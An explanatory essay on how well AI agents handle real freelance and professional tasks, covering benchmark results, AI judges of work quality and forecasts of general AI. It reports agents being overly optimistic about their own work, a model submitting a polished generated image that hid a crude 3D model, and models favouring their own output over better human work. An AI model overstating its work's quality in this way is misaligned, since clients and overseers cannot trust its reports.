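Real jobs are messier than games. *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a test that Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety built from 240 projects by freelance professionals. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis, and the median one took a person 11.5 hours. Trained reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

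The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test appeared in October 2025. In July 2026, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now lists its score as 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement probably came from better scaffolds and larger budgets, as the limit per project rose from $30 originally to $150 for Fable 5. Newer models would probably score higher.

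These percentages are hard to compare with human ability, because a second freelancer wouldn't always match the first one either. The test also leaves out work that involves dealing with clients. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the test's projects are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI could take over whole professions.

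A coordinator could prevent some of the failures. When Scale Labs examined rejected work from earlier agents, 36% of it was incomplete, with files missing or videos cut short. A careful check against the client's brief would catch many of these problems. But 46% was of poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and a coordinator can't make a module draw better. It could only request another attempt or find a better module.

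Longer projects were not harder for the agents on this test. An agent may be unable to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet it can finish hours of programming in minutes. In contrast, success dropped sharply as tasks grew longer on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that Clark describes in *Import AI 464*. Its 108 tasks require agents to work across several programs and websites, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. Agents had particular trouble tracking many items and adapting when the requirements changed. Difficulty therefore seems to depend less on how long a task takes a person than on how much the agent has to keep consistent.

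More recent models still leave a lot of work unfinished. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 professional tasks from 55 specialised industries. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, and its average score of 77.4% suggests that it often completes most of a task. The five best entries use models from four companies and four different scaffolds, yet their pass rates are within about four points of each other. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold, but it suggests that a better coordinator alone is unlikely to close the gap.

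### Judging one's own work

An agent that completes most of a job could still be very useful if it could tell what was wrong with its work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were usually too optimistic about their own work, so it added a second agent that opened the files and criticised the work as a demanding client would. The first agent revised the work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. This improved the results, though the Center didn't publish a comparison showing by how much.

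The Center also tried replacing its human reviewers with an AI judge. It set the judge's standard so that the judge accepted about as much work from earlier models as people did, and then tested it on newer ones:

| Model | Work people accepted | Work the AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

At most 44% (8.33 / 18.8) of the Opus work the judge approved was good enough, even if the judge accepted everything that people accepted. For GPT-5.5, the figure was at most 35%. The judge made mistakes partly because checking a project takes many of the same skills as doing it. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge had to open the model in design software to detect this.

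The judge was much better at ranking the models, and its order closely matched the human one. A coordinator could therefore use such a judge to choose the best of several attempts, but not to decide whether any of them was ready for a customer.

No model met the standard for employees in Epoch AI's November 2026 tests on its own work, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were almost tied on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. The models also tended to prefer their own work to better work by people.

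Checking results is part of a task coordinator's job, so supporters of the two-part claim can say that a better coordinator would fill this gap. But that coordinator would need good judgement, and building that in may be most of the remaining work.

### How hard the remaining gaps are

Herd expects the remaining parts to follow quickly because a language model can do most of what each one requires. For instance, a model can check its own reasoning by applying its existing intelligence to its output. Herd worked on two large projects to connect parts of older cognitive architectures and describes the experience as a nightmare. But language models should make such connections easier because they can interpret another part's output and adjust to it.

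The second point has good evidence, such as the coding tool that built much better robot controls for Astra. The evidence for the first is weaker, since the AI judge approved far too much of the other models' work it assessed.

Bouchard takes the opposite view and lists six unsolved research problems: planning at several levels, continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, handling unfamiliar situations, and reliability. In November 2025 Bouchard wrote that language models had made no progress on any of them, and concluded that AGI was very unlikely within five to ten years. Readers objected at the time that models had already improved at unfamiliar puzzles, and given Astra's results, the claim of no progress can't be defended. Bouchard's point about reliability is stronger. Some jobs require success 99.999% of the time, and going from 90% to 99% may be much harder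 than reaching 90%.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, are closer to Herd, but they separate the easier gaps from the harder ones. They expect ordinary research and engineering to recover most of the points GPT-5 lost. On one set of spatial puzzles, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with 88.9% for people. They are also optimistic about models' grasp of everyday physics, although the best models barely beat chance at telling whether a video was physically possible. The exception is continual learning, which they think will need a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models in 2024, but not a completely new kind of AI.

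Automated researchers might find that breakthrough. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, doubts it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he asks how a system without a child's basic ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. But an inventor doesn't need to have the ability they are inventing, and AI has since solved mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for just as long. Patel's objection is more convincing for research that depends on months of accumulated experience, because a system that can't learn from its own experiments will probably still need people to do that learning.

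### What forecasters were asked

Forecasts of general AI vary widely, partly because they are about different events. For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 475 people, mostly academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The question was about a method and specified no date. Respondents who expected an assembly of modules to succeed could have given the same answer as those who thought AI needed entirely new ideas.

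In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of prediction. General AI could arrive earlier because its standard is much less demanding. It only has to do nearly all mental work, and many competent people aren't in the top tenth of their profession. The panel also answered in April and May, before the year's most impressive results in mathematics and on unfamiliar games.

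Khoja's date is about 20 years earlier than the panel's. He gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model that scores above 95% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. To pass that threshold, a model would have to earn more than half the points for storing memories, so the forecast assumes major progress in continual learning. But it doesn't require the model to be as good as a top lawyer or engineer, which helps to explain the gap between his date and the panel's.

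Other dates come from company leaders. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said in September 2026 that it had reached its earlier goal of an automated research intern. The 2028 target covers only one profession and was set by a company that benefits from optimism about its products, so it isn't comparable with a probability of general AI.

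In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will limit how quickly AI changes society. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and on open-ended work. If they are right, a system could do very well on tests years before anyone trusted it to run a business.

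These forecasts cover any kind of system, so they set an upper limit on the chance that the modular route will produce a general AI by a given date. Someone who shares Khoja's view would give that route at most a 50% chance by the end of 2028. The chance that the two additions alone will be enough must be lower still, because his forecast depends on a breakthrough in continual learning that neither of them provides.
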